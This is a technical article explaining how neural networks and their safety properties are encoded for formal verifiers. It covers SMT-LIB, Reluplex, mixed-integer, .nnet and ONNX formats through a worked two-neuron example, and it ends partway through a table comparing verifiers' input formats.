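# How neural networks and their safety properties are written down for automated verifiers

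## The network, the property and the question a verifier answers

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained neural network behaves in a stated way on every input in some set, including inputs nobody has tested. A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. Marabou and α,β-CROWN are two well-known examples, and since 2020 the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers. Work on verification began with networks that control autonomous systems and later spread to image classifiers and similar networks. Even very accurate classifiers can change their answer when someone alters the input too slightly for a person to notice, which is a much more serious problem in a self-driving car than in a photo album.

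A verifier needs two descriptions from its user, one of the network and one of the property to check. The user can rely on a proof only to the extent that both descriptions are accurate.

### Networks as functions, properties as implications

A verifier analyzes a trained network whose weights are fixed. The same m input numbers always produce the same n output numbers, so the network is a function f: ℝᵐ → ℝⁿ. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) represents this function as a graph in which each node performs one small operation. Most operations are either affine (multiply the incoming numbers by constants, add them up, and add another constant) or activation functions, which are nonlinear. The most common activation function in verified networks is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

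What should one prove about f? When Alan Turing proved a program correct in 1949, the program computed factorials, and factorials have a definition to prove it against. Nobody has a definition of "picture of a cat". Albarghouthi concludes that full correctness is out of reach for most networks and that people have to settle for partial statements, usually of the form

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

The precondition P defines a set of inputs, and the postcondition Q specifies what must be true of the outputs. Neither refers to how the network computes those outputs.

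In ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, networks are used to choose how an autonomous aircraft should turn when another aircraft comes near. They compute a score for each possible action, and the aircraft takes the one with the lowest score. In one ACAS Xu property, P limits the inputs to cases where the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away while the autonomous aircraft is fast, and Q requires the score for "do nothing" to be below 1,500. Local robustness, the most studied property, has the same form. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) defines it for an input x₀ with correct class c. P allows every x whose coordinates each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε, and Q requires the score of c to exceed the score of every other class.

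Most verification work has been done on properties that are a single implication over a single input, but some reasonable requirements do not fit this form. "A larger house never gets a lower price" compares the outputs for two inputs, and "the compressed network agrees with the original" involves two networks. Fairness criteria such as the one in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) are about probabilities over a whole population of inputs.

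### From property to query

Verifiers attack the implication from the other side. The property is false exactly when some input satisfies P while its output breaks Q, so a verifier receives the negation as a question:

is there an x with P(x) and not Q(f(x))?

This is the query, and an x that satisfies it is a counterexample to the property. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes verification algorithms as either finding a counterexample or concluding that none exists.

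Negating a property also changes its inequalities and connectives. A strict inequality becomes a non-strict one in the opposite direction. For example, *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) starts from the property y₀ > y₁ on a box of inputs and gives its verifier the constraint y₀ ≤ y₁. "And" becomes "or". Robustness for a ten-class classifier requires nine inequalities to hold, so the query has nine alternatives, any one of which is enough for a violation. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that VNN-COMP follows this convention, with each specification file defining what would count as a counterexample.

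The person who writes the query usually has to negate the desired property. Cordeiro and colleagues count this among the weaknesses of the competition's query language, because it accepts only existence questions. Their paper uses Q for the desired behaviour, while *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) use it for the behaviour to be ruled out. A reader who confuses the two conventions will reverse the meaning of every verdict.

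### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two inputs, x0 and x1, each between 0 and 1, and compute

h1 = ReLU(x0 − x1)
h2 = ReLU(x0 + x1 − 1)
y = h1 + h2

The output never exceeds 1. Each ReLU returns either its argument or zero, so there are four cases, and in each one y is a linear expression.

| x0 − x1 | x0 + x1 − 1 | y | Why y ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | 0 | immediate |
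| zero or more | negative | x0 − x1 | x0 is at most 1, x1 at least 0 |
| negative | zero or more | x0 + x1 − 1 | both inputs are at most 1 |
| zero or more | zero or more | 2·x0 − 1 | x1 cancels, x0 is at most 1 |

Now put two queries to a verifier, both over the same input box. "Is there an input with y > 1?" has the answer no, by the table. "Is there an input with y ≥ 1?" has the answer yes: at (1, 0) the first neuron gives 1, the second gives 0, and y is exactly 1. (In fact y equals 1 along the whole edge where x0 = 1.)

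Both answers are right, because the first query negates the true property y ≤ 1 and the second negates the false property y < 1. But someone who means to check y ≤ 1 and types "≥" instead of ">" in the query will get a valid counterexample to y < 1, which nobody claimed, and no verifier can detect the mistake. Tools also may not support both symbols. The grammar of VNN-LIB 2.0, the new version of the competition's query language, includes strict and non-strict comparisons (Roy, Antony and colleagues, *VNN-LIB 2.0*, 2026). However, Ladner and colleagues report that Agate, a newcomer to the 2026 competition, entered with a parser that did not support strict inequality.

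### What the verdicts mean

The true answer to a query is either satisfiable (*sat*), if some input meets all its constraints, or unsatisfiable (*unsat*), if none does. Sat means that the property fails, and unsat means that it holds. A mistake in the precondition is therefore dangerous. If P requires x0 to be at least 2 and at most 1, no input qualifies, so the query is unsat and the property holds whatever the network computes.

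In practice, a verifier can also return *unknown*, meaning that the method finished without deciding whether the property holds, or *timeout*, meaning that it reached the time limit first. Neither outcome is evidence about the network. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct sat or unsat, nothing for an unknown or a timeout, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer, so a tool that guesses needs fifteen correct results to offset one wrong answer.

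A sat verdict is much easier for an outsider to check than an unsat verdict, because it comes with an input that anyone can run the network on. An unsat verdict covers infinitely many inputs and usually comes without a proof. Some verifiers, including Marabou, can write out a proof for a separate program to check, but Ladner and colleagues still list compulsory proofs for unsat as a longer-term goal of the competition. When two tools disagree, the organisers therefore require the one that reported a violation to produce a valid counterexample.

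Soundness and completeness describe how far one may trust a verifier. Boetius and colleagues call an algorithm sound if it yields only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and complete if it yields one or the other for every network in finite time. Zhou and colleagues use "sound" more narrowly, to mean that no counterexample exists whenever the verifier declares a property proved. This narrower sense covers the result that is harder to check, since a false counterexample is easy to expose. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Completeness alone may be of little practical use, because the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks and a complete verifier can take longer than anyone will wait.

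A verifier's code can be unsound even when its algorithm is sound. At VNN-COMP 2023, the Marabou team's entry marked every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark as verified. No competitor could produce a counterexample to any of them, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou called.

### Why samples cannot settle it

Trying many inputs and looking at the outputs takes little computation, but it can only prove a property false, not true. In the small network, the property y < 1 is false, but the inputs that violate it form one edge of the square. An edge has no area, so a point drawn at random from the square lands on it with probability zero. A million random trials would all give y below 1, and the property would appear to hold.

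Random sampling can still miss violations when they are not limited to exact ties. If the property is y ≤ 0.999, the violating inputs fill a thin strip covering about 1/2000 of the square, and a thousand random samples miss the strip entirely about six times in ten. This example has only two inputs, while image classifiers have hundreds or thousands.

A more effective search follows the slope of the network's output towards a violation of the property, as adversarial attacks do. Zhou and colleagues set out to create counterexamples that these attacks would miss. They chose random points near ordinary inputs and trained networks to misclassify those points while resisting attack everywhere else, then discarded every planted counterexample that a stronger attack could still find. They also had to keep the misclassification slight, since a large error made the planted point easier to find. This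 left 206 hidden counterexamples across 26 networks. The correct answer for these instances is known to be sat, so a verifier that returns unsat has a bug, and the benchmark exposed bugs in the verifiers α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a version of the benchmark, since added to the competition, in which every instance is sat.

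SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, works by sampling. It spreads test points evenly over the input box, refines the most promising ones by numerical optimisation, and answers unsat if the range of outputs it has observed does not overlap the forbidden region. These unsat answers are unsound, as the tool's own description acknowledges, because the true range may extend beyond the observed one.

### Why separate ranges are too loose

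A proof needs a range that contains every value the output can take, even if the range is wider than necessary. The simplest way to get one is interval arithmetic, which starts from the bounds on the inputs and carries a lower and an upper bound through each operation in turn. In the small network, x0 − x1 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 lies between 0 and 1. Likewise, x0 + x1 − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so h2 lies between 0 and 1. Adding the ranges of h1 and h2 gives a range of 0 to 2 for y.

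That result is sound but useless for the query y > 1. Each neuron's range is exact on its own. Neuron h1 reaches 1 at (1, 0), and h2 reaches 1 at (1, 1). They never both reach 1 at the same input, but two separate ranges cannot record that. Albarghouthi calls the interval method non-relational for this reason and gives a starker example, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 the intervals allow anything from −1 to 1.

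A bound of 2 does not refute the property. *Fit-LRP* (2026) notes that, in verification by bounds generally, a bound that fails to prove the claim is often just too loose. A verifier that stops there has to answer "unknown". SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in 2026, tries an attack and some bounds somewhat tighter than plain intervals, then answers "unknown" if these don't settle the question.

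The standard remedy is branch and bound, which splits the problem into pieces and bounds each one. We can cut the square into strips according to x1. On a strip where x1 runs from a to b, h1 is at most 1 − a and h2 is at most b, so y is at most 1 + (b − a). Two strips lower the bound from 2 to 1.5, and seven rounds of halving lower it to about 1.008, but it never reaches 1. Boetius and colleagues give interval arithmetic with repeated halving of the input as an example of a complete method, but that seems to need some slack between the property's bound and the true maximum of y. The property y ≤ 1 has no slack, so the halving would never end.

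Splitting on the neurons works better. Each case fixes whether each ReLU passes its argument on or returns zero, and y is kept as an expression in the inputs. This gives the four-row table above, where x1 cancels in the last row and the bound is exactly 1. But the number of cases can grow exponentially, from four with two ReLUs to more than 10³⁰ with a hundred. Much of the engineering in modern verifiers goes into avoiding most of these cases.

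SobolBox can treat a network as a black box that turns inputs into outputs. But to get the cancellation in the last row, a verifier needs a written description of the network that includes every operation, connection and weight.

### Two descriptions and a movable line

A verifier receives a model, which gives f in full, and a query, which gives P and the negation of Q. These are now usually two files, the model in the exchange format ONNX and the query in VNN-LIB. The query file does not contain the network or name one, so, as Cordeiro and colleagues observe, only the two files together define a problem. General-purpose solvers for logical formulas instead take the whole problem as a single text. Roy and colleagues defend keeping the model and query separate as a deliberate choice that lets people verify the same file they deploy, instead of a translation made for the solver.

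The boundary between the model and the property is not mathematically fixed, however, because parts of the property can be moved into the model. If the small network is given one more operation, z = y − 1, the query "y > 1" becomes "z > 0", and the threshold is now inside the model. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) shows that extra layers can encode any combination of "and" and "or" over linear inequalities on the outputs. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that any common query can be rewritten for a network with a single output that only has to be positive. Agate combines the model and the entire query into one model before it starts.

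The model file can also include or omit input preprocessing. For example, an image classifier may need pixel values scaled from 0–255 to 0–1. If the file includes the scaling step, a tolerance of two grey levels is ε = 2 in the query. If the file omits it, the same tolerance is ε = 2/255, and a query with ε = 2 would cover pixel values that no image can have.

Several people could decide where the model ends and the property begins: the engineer who exports the network, the person who writes the query, the designers of the two formats, or the developer of a verifier that accepts some constructions and rejects others. Where they draw the line affects which properties anyone can state, and whether the function in the proof is still the one that runs in the aircraft.

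## Networks written out as constraints, 2010 to 2018

The first verifiers encoded the network and the property together in a single formula, which they passed to a solver. The formula has a variable for every input, intermediate value and output of the network. Some of its constraints relate these variables as the network does, and the rest express the query. An assignment of numbers that satisfies all the constraints contains the counterexample and every value the network computes from it.

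### The small network as a formula

Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) decide whether a formula can be true when it combines arithmetic statements with "and", "or" and "not". Their standard text language, SMT-LIB, puts each operator in front of its arguments, so h1 + h2 becomes (+ h1 h2). Here is the query "is there an input with y > 1?" for the two-neuron network, with z1 and z2 as the values before each ReLU:

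```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const x0 Real) (declare-const x1 Real)
(declare-const z1 Real) (declare-const h1 Real)
(declare-const z2 Real) (declare-const h2 Real)
(declare-const y Real)

(assert (and (>= x0 0) (<= x0 1)))
(assert (and (>= x1 0) (<= x1 1)))

(assert (= z1 (- x0 x1)))
(assert (= z2 (- (+ x0 x1) 1)))
(assert (= h1 (ite (>= z1 0) z1 0)))
(assert (= h2 (ite (>= z2 0) z2 0)))
(assert (= y (+ h1 h2)))

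(assert (> y 1))
(check-sat)
```

The first two assertions give the input box, the next five give the network, and the last is the negated property. "ite" stands for if-then-else. It is not linear, so the solver splits it into two cases, one where z1 ≥ 0 and h1 = z1 and one where z1 < 0 and h1 = 0. The two ReLUs together produce the same four cases as the table we worked through by hand. Each case has only linear constraints, and the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving them, finds that all four contradict y > 1, so the solver returns unsat. If the last assertion used ">=" instead of ">", the solver could return x0 = 1, x1 = 0, z1 = 1, h1 = 1, z2 = 0, h2 = 0 and y = 1.

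### Three neurons and 27 hours

The 2018 survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* credits Pulina and Tacchella with the seminal contribution, their 2010 paper *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. Their network had six inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. It predicted the position of a robot arm's hand along one axis from the angles of the arm's six joints. They wanted to prove that the prediction always stayed between −0.35 and 0.35 metres.

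The hidden neurons used the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ), a smooth curve that linear constraints cannot express exactly. Pulina and Tacchella covered the curve with boxes of width p. The slope is at most 1/4, so a box of height p/4 is enough to contain the curve across its width. They then gave the solver HySAT the boxes, the input ranges and the negated safety condition as one combination of linear constraints. An unsat answer meant that the real network was safe too. A sat answer might be due only to the looseness of the boxes, so their tool, NeVer, ran the real network on the input HySAT had found. If the output was safe, NeVer reduced p and tried again.

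This took about six seconds to prove a range of ±0.575 metres, some 64% wider than the one they wanted. For narrower ranges NeVer found genuine violations. Precision was expensive, though. Pulina and Tacchella also checked the easier range of ±0.65 with three box widths and recorded the size of HySAT's internal encoding, in yes/no variables and in clauses ("or" statements over those variables):

| Box width p | Variables | Clauses | HySAT time |
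|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 seconds |
| 0.05 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30 seconds |
| 0.005 | 50,774 | 443,400 | about 27 hours |

All three rows describe the same three neurons. NeVer also took a training set, some training settings and the two safety thresholds as input, and trained the network itself. It had no input for a network that was already trained.

### ACAS Xu and the 2³⁰⁰ cases

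Two linear pieces describe a ReLU exactly, so it doesn't need to be approximated with boxes. However, each ReLU can double the number of cases a verifier has to consider. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, which gives up to 2^300 cases per network.

The developers of ACAS Xu first stored its collision avoidance advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about the memory of certified avionics hardware. They then explored neural networks that could replace the table in under 3 MB. The table has seven dimensions: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft are no longer vertically separated, and the previous advisory. The developers trained one network for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories, 45 in total. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and scores five possible advisories: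 clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Each has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total.

A network with 300 ReLUs can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many are impossible because one neuron's state often determines another's, but a solver that splits first and does the arithmetic afterwards has to rule these out one by one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that this worst case also occurs in practice, and that the generic encoding works only for very small networks.

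### A constraint made for the ReLU

The Reluplex solver postpones splitting each ReLU into its active and inactive cases. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and links them with a constraint ReLU(input, output), which the solver supports directly alongside linear equations and inequalities. A network and its query can then be written as a single list of constraints that must all hold.

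Simplex starts with a value for every variable, keeps the equations true, and moves out-of-bounds variables back within their bounds one at a time. Reluplex also allows a neuron's values before and after the ReLU to be inconsistent until it repairs them. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with one input and two hidden neurons, where the goal is to find an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All values start at 0. The output is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5, and the output equation then forces the first neuron's "after" value to 0.5. Its "before" value is still 0, which violates the ReLU, so the solver raises that to 0.5 too. The equations then set the input to 0.5 and the second neuron's "before" value to −0.5, which is consistent with its "after" value of 0. The solver has found a valid input without splitting on either neuron.

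Harder cases still require splits. Katz and colleagues split on a neuron only after correcting the same pair five times, and they kept tightening the bounds on every variable during the search. If the lower bound on a "before" value becomes positive, that neuron is active and needs no split. After they had split on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined whether each of the others was active.

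The test of this idea used two ACAS Xu networks and eight simple queries about whether one output could reach a given value, with a four-hour limit per query. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds. Given the if-then-else encoding, the SMT solvers Yices and MathSat solved two queries each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five.

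This is good evidence that off-the-shelf solvers were not enough, but weaker evidence that the ReLU constraint made the difference. The SMT solvers also used exact arithmetic, which Katz and colleagues say is usually at least ten times slower than Reluplex's floating-point arithmetic, and they name both the arithmetic and the ReLU constraint as causes. All eight queries were satisfiable, so the comparison did not include any proofs.

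The second experiment, which produced the proofs, covered ten properties, including the one about a distant, slow intruder. Reluplex proved that property for 41 of the 45 networks, using about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits in total, and timed out on the other four. Running time depended heavily on the size of the input region. Around one test point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that no input change of up to 0.01 altered the advice, and about four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1.

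Another property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score under the same conditions. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks it applied to. Katz and colleagues explain that this was later judged acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. The solver had correctly found violations of a property that was stricter than necessary.

### ReLUs with a yes/no variable

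Gurobi received the networks in a different form, as a mixed-integer program. This is a set of linear constraints in which some variables may take only whole-number values. To encode h = ReLU(z) one needs bounds l ≤ z ≤ u, with l negative and u positive, and a variable a that is either 0 or 1:

h ≥ z
h ≥ 0
h ≤ z − l(1 − a)
h ≤ u·a

In the small network, z1 = x0 − x1 and z2 = x0 + x1 − 1 both range from −1 to 1, so l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons, and the last two constraints become h ≤ z + 1 − a and h ≤ a. If a = 0, then h ≤ 0 and h ≥ 0 make h zero, and h ≥ z requires z ≤ 0. The remaining constraint, h ≤ z + 1, only repeats that z is at least −1. If a = 1, then h ≤ z and h ≥ z make h equal to z, and h ≥ 0 requires z ≥ 0. The four constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly, and a indicates which piece applies.

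A mixed-integer solver usually starts by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1, because this leaves an ordinary linear problem. The two upper limits on h then together give h ≤ (z + 1)/2. Adding the bounds for both neurons gives y ≤ x0 + 1/2, so y is at most 1.5, which is better than the 2 from separate ranges but not enough to prove y ≤ 1. The solver now fixes a1, the variable for the first neuron. If a1 = 0, then h1 = 0, and since h2 never exceeds 1, y ≤ 1 without splitting the second neuron. If a1 = 1, the second neuron needs its two cases, which makes three cases in total instead of four.

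These savings depend on the bounds. Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi a version in which a "very large positive constant" M replaces both −l and u. With M = 1,000, the first estimate for the small network is 1,000.5 instead of 1.5, and the case a1 = 0 no longer finishes early.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, showed how much the bounds l and u affect verification time. Their verifier computes l and u for each neuron before the main search, first by interval arithmetic and then, only where it might help, by solving a linear program. A neuron with l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0 is stable, meaning that it stays on one piece of the ReLU for the whole input region, so it needs no yes/no variable. On a classifier of handwritten digits, verification took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. When they replaced l and u with −M and M, where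 M was the larger of |l| and |u|, the average rose to about 4,600 seconds.

Tjeng and colleagues' verifier accepts networks made of piecewise-linear layers, including convolutions, max-pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks. The input set must be a union of regions with flat sides, and the output condition can be any combination of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". They report that it runs 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex on small digit classifiers, although they took the Reluplex times from another group's paper. This suggests that Gurobi did poorly in the earlier comparison more because of the encoding than because of mixed-integer solving itself.

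Their largest network had 107,496 ReLUs, and the solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the test images. But the network had been trained to be robust, and it misclassified 73% of ordinary test images. The number of ReLUs is also a poor measure of difficulty. Two of their digit classifiers shared an architecture with 4,804 ReLUs, but the one with about 121 unstable neurons per image took 3.5 seconds, while the one with 546 took 136 seconds.

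Bounds that are too tight can make a satisfiable query come back unsat, a risk that the SMT version doesn't have. If u = 0.4 for both neurons of the small network, the constraints exclude every input that would push z1 or z2 above 0.4. Then y cannot exceed 0.8, and the query y ≥ 1 comes back unsat even though (1, 0) satisfies it. Correct bounds hold only for the input box they were computed from. A wider box needs new bounds, so the part of the formula that describes the network depends on the property.

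### The .nnet file

Typing 300 neurons into a solver by hand is out of the question, so the ACAS Xu networks travelled in files. The .nnet format dates from 2016 and was made for collision avoidance networks of this kind. It is plain text, and the small network fits in fourteen lines:

```
// two-neuron example
2,2,1,2,
2,2,1,
0,
0.0,0.0,
1.0,1.0,
0.0,0.0,0.0,
1.0,1.0,1.0,
1.0,-1.0,
1.0,1.0,
0.0,
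-1.0,
1.0,1.0,
0.0,
```

The comment is followed by the number of layers (not counting the input), the number of inputs and outputs, and the largest layer size, then the size of each layer, then a flag that is no longer used. The next two lines give the minimum and maximum of each input. The two after that give the means and ranges for normalisation, with one value for each input and one shared by all outputs. The rest of the file contains the weights and biases, layer by layer.

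The word "ReLU" does not appear in the file. According to JuliaReach's *FileFormats module*, the documentation of a Julia library that reads these files, the format implies a ReLU on every layer but the last. A program that doesn't follow this convention loads a different network. This seems to have happened in version 2.0 of the verification platform CAISAR, whose reader added a ReLU after every layer. The reader in CAISAR 5.0 makes an explicit exception for the last one. Tests on the small network would not detect the extra ReLU, because y is never negative. In an ACAS Xu network, it would turn all negative scores into zeros, which matters because the lowest score decides what the aircraft does.

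Normalisation is easier to get wrong. The developers trained the network on inputs from which they had subtracted the mean before dividing by the range. The property about the distant intruder requires the aircraft's own speed to be at least 1,145 feet per second and the intruder's to be at most 60. If the mean is the midpoint of each speed interval and the range is its width (650 and 1,100 for the aircraft, 600 and 1,200 for the intruder), these limits become 0.45 and −0.45. Such round numbers suggest that someone chose the limits in normalised units and then converted them to feet per second.

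The file has no place for a property, so users stated it separately in the form their tool required. In Reluplex, a property is written as bounds on variables. To check whether "clear of conflict" can get the lowest score when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the user adds a new variable for each difference between that score and another, and limits all four to zero or less. Katz and colleagues leave strict inequalities out of the basic input language for simplicity, so it has only =, ≤ and ≥. The description of their first property requires the "clear of conflict" score to stay below a threshold, but the formal definition allows it to equal that threshold, 1,500.

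Marabou's .nnet reader has a setting that builds the normalisation into the network. It is off by default, and the user must then write the property in normalised values. A user who forgets this and enters 1,145 specifies a speed of more than a million feet per second, so any resulting proof covers only speeds that no aircraft reaches.

### A fixed meaning at the price of a second network

An SMT-LIB formula is self-contained: its symbols have standard mathematical meanings, so anyone can give the same text to another solver without first agreeing on what a layer does. It is also flexible, because the network is written as constraints like any others. Katz and colleagues wrote the same network into a formula twice, with separate inputs, to check whether any two nearby inputs anywhere could produce very different outputs. They could rule this out only for small networks, because the formula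 had twice as many ReLUs and the inputs were unrestricted, but stating the question took no new language. Intermediate values also have names, so a user can ask whether h1 and h2 are ever both positive.

A formula that writes out a network as constraints can be much larger than the network itself, which is a drawback even before the search begins. A convolution, for example, slides one small grid of weights across an image. With a 3 × 3 grid and a 28 × 28 image, the network stores nine weights, but the formula needs 676 equations with nine coefficients each, and real networks use many such grids.

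The more serious problem is that the aircraft runs a program, while the proof is about constraints that someone derived from the program's weights. Even experts can get the constraints wrong. Katz and colleagues describe their two-neuron example as a network whose output always equals its input, but their equations for it compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is |x|. Their query allows only inputs from 0 to 1, where the two functions agree, so the answer is still correct. If the query had allowed negative inputs, the answer could have been wrong for the network they describe.

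Separate formats for each tool made such slips harder to catch and results harder to compare. In *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) argue that the lack of a common standard for networks and properties made it much harder to reproduce results and share benchmarks. The 45 ACAS Xu networks have since moved to ONNX. VeriVITAL's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for the verifier NNV, loads each network from its own ONNX file and keeps the property in a separate file.

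Verifiers still use constraints, but now mostly generate them internally. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on Reluplex's encoding for convolutional networks. The changelog of CAISAR (2024) lists an automatic translation from ONNX, added in June 2023, for solvers that read only SMT-LIB. Users then do not have to write out the formula, but the proof depends on the translator reading the ONNX file the same way as the software that runs the network.

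## ONNX files as the description of the network, from 2017

Verifiers now usually read the network from an ONNX file. According to *CAMUS* (2019), Facebook and Microsoft started ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) as an open format that works across machine-learning frameworks. The first version of its operator list dates from 2017, and in November 2019 ONNX joined LF AI, a Linux Foundation body that hosts open-source AI projects. The format was designed to move networks between programs rather than to prove things about them. *CAMUS*, a paper on specifying perception systems using simulators, was an early attempt to use it together with SMT-LIB for verification.

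### What the file holds

An ONNX file contains a model, which consists of a graph and information about how to read it. The most important information is the operator set, or opset. This is a numbered edition of ONNX's list of operators, such as Conv for convolution and Relu for ReLU. The number matters because the list keeps changing. Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2023), in *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, counted 149 additions and 217 updates over the first 18 editions.

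The graph is a list of nodes, each of which calls one operator. Nodes pass tensors to each other by name, so every node that lists h among its inputs receives the output named h. The ONNX specification forbids cycles and requires each node to appear after the nodes whose outputs it uses. The file stores weights and biases as named tensors called initializers. Settings such as the step size of a convolution are attributes of the node.

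The graph also declares a name, an element type (usually 32-bit floating point) and a shape for each of its inputs and outputs. The shape must specify the number of dimensions but can leave their sizes unspecified.

Under the ONNX specification, a model without random operators is a stateless function, so the same input should always give the same output. This matches the function f: ℝᵐ → ℝⁿ that verifiers need, except that the model uses floating-point rather than real numbers. However, if a tensor is both an initializer and a graph input, its stored value is only a default, and the software that runs the model may let the caller replace it. A verifier that treats such weights as constants proves the property only for the stored values.

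### The small network in three nodes

ONNX files are binary, but the format also has a text notation. In that notation the two-neuron network looks like this:

```
<ir_version: 8, opset_import: ["" : 13]>
small (float[1,2] x) => (float[1,1] y)
<
  float[2,2] W1 = {1.0, -1.0, 1.0, 1.0},
  float[2] b1 = {0.0, -1.0},
  float[2,1] W2 = {1.0, 1.0}
>
{
  z = Gemm <transB = 1> (x, W1, b1)
  h = Relu (z)
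  y = Gemm (h, W2)
}
```

Gemm, short for general matrix multiplication, multiplies two matrices and can add a bias. The attribute transB = 1 swaps the rows and columns of the second matrix before multiplying, so each row of W1 = [[1, −1], [1, 1]] holds the weights of one neuron. The first node computes z = (x0 − x1, x0 + x1 − 1). W2 is already a column, so the last node adds the two entries of h without transB.

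Unlike the .nnet version, this file shows where the ReLU is, so a reader doesn't have to know a convention about the last layer. It omits the input ranges and normalisation constants, so anyone who wants normalisation inside the model has to add nodes for it. For large networks, the file is also much more compact than a formula, because a whole convolution is a single node. But h1 and h2 are now identified only by their positions in the tensor h.

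Unlike an SMT solver, a program that reads this file needs its own code for Gemm and Relu. If that code ignores transB, nothing crashes, because W1 is square and the shapes still fit, but z becomes (x0 + x1, x1 − x0 − 1). At (1, 1) the output is then 2 instead of 1, and the program returns sat for the query "y > 1". A test at (1, 0) would not reveal the error, since both versions give 1 there. Running the counterexample through ordinary ONNX software would reveal it, but in another network the same mistake might produce a false unsat.

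### From the training framework to the file

In PyTorch, which 89% of the engineers surveyed by Jajal and colleagues used, a network is a Python program with no fixed graph for an exporter to copy. The exporter can get a graph by tracing, which means running the program on a sample input and recording the operations it performs.

A plain trace contains only the path that the sample input took through the program. For example, if a program returns x when x is at least zero and −x otherwise, tracing it on x = 2 produces a graph that returns its input unchanged, which is wrong for every negative number. ONNX has had operators for branches and loops since release 1.3, but they don't help here because the trace contains no branch to translate.

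Next, the exporter replaces each recorded operation with one or more ONNX operators. For example, PyTorch's torch.max can return both the largest value in each row and its position, which requires two ONNX operators, ReduceMax and ArgMax. The exporter may then simplify the graph before writing the file.

It also has to handle the batch dimension and dropout, both left over from training. Frameworks process many inputs at once, so the first axis of the input tensor normally counts the examples in a batch. That is why x has the shape 1 × 2 above rather than 2. Most properties concern one input at a time, so a verifier needs the batch dimension to be 1, whether the file fixes it or leaves it open. Dropout sets randomly chosen values to zero during training and does nothing afterwards, so an exporter or importer can delete it from a finished network. If someone exports the network in training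 mode by mistake, dropout stays active and f is no longer a function, because the same input can give different outputs.

### From the file into the verifier

A verifier translates the ONNX file again, into its own internal form. NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support* describes two ways to do this for NNV, a verifier written in MATLAB. The recommended way is to load the file as a MATLAB network with MATLAB's importer, then convert that to an NNV network with the function `matlab2nnv`. The other way is to convert the file directly to an NNV network.

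On the recommended route, the user specifies the order of the axes in the InputDataFormats setting. "BC" means batch then channels, for plain lists of numbers, "BCSS" means batch, channels and two spatial axes, for images, and "BCSSS" adds a third spatial axis, for three-dimensional volumes. Programs differ in where they put the colour channels. When a 32 × 32 RGB image is flattened, the second number is the red value of the second pixel if channels come first, but the green value of the first pixel if they come last. If a query lists bounds in one order and the network uses the other, the query describes a scrambled picture, and a robustness proof around that picture is valid but useless because it doesn't apply to the intended image.

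Loading an ONNX file does not check that the model is valid. ONNX supplies a validity checker, but its security documentation warns that a program has to call it explicitly after loading. Without that call, the loaded model can contain nodes that break the specification.

The importer may then find an operator that the verifier doesn't support. The specification requires an implementation to support every operator in the declared set or reject the model. Read literally, this would rule out almost all verifiers, since each supports only a fraction of the list. In practice, a verifier can instead reject any model that uses an unsupported operator. This is annoying for the user but safe, and much better than skipping the node.

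### Thirteen verifiers and one translator

ONNX did not give verifiers a common input format straight away. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *DNNV*, compared what 13 of them accepted:

| Verifiers | Network | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | its own .nnet format | written into the verifier's code |
| Neurify | a different .nnet format | written into the verifier's code |
| Planet, BaB, BaBSB | RLV, a format for both | RLV |
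| MIPVerify | Julia code | Julia code |
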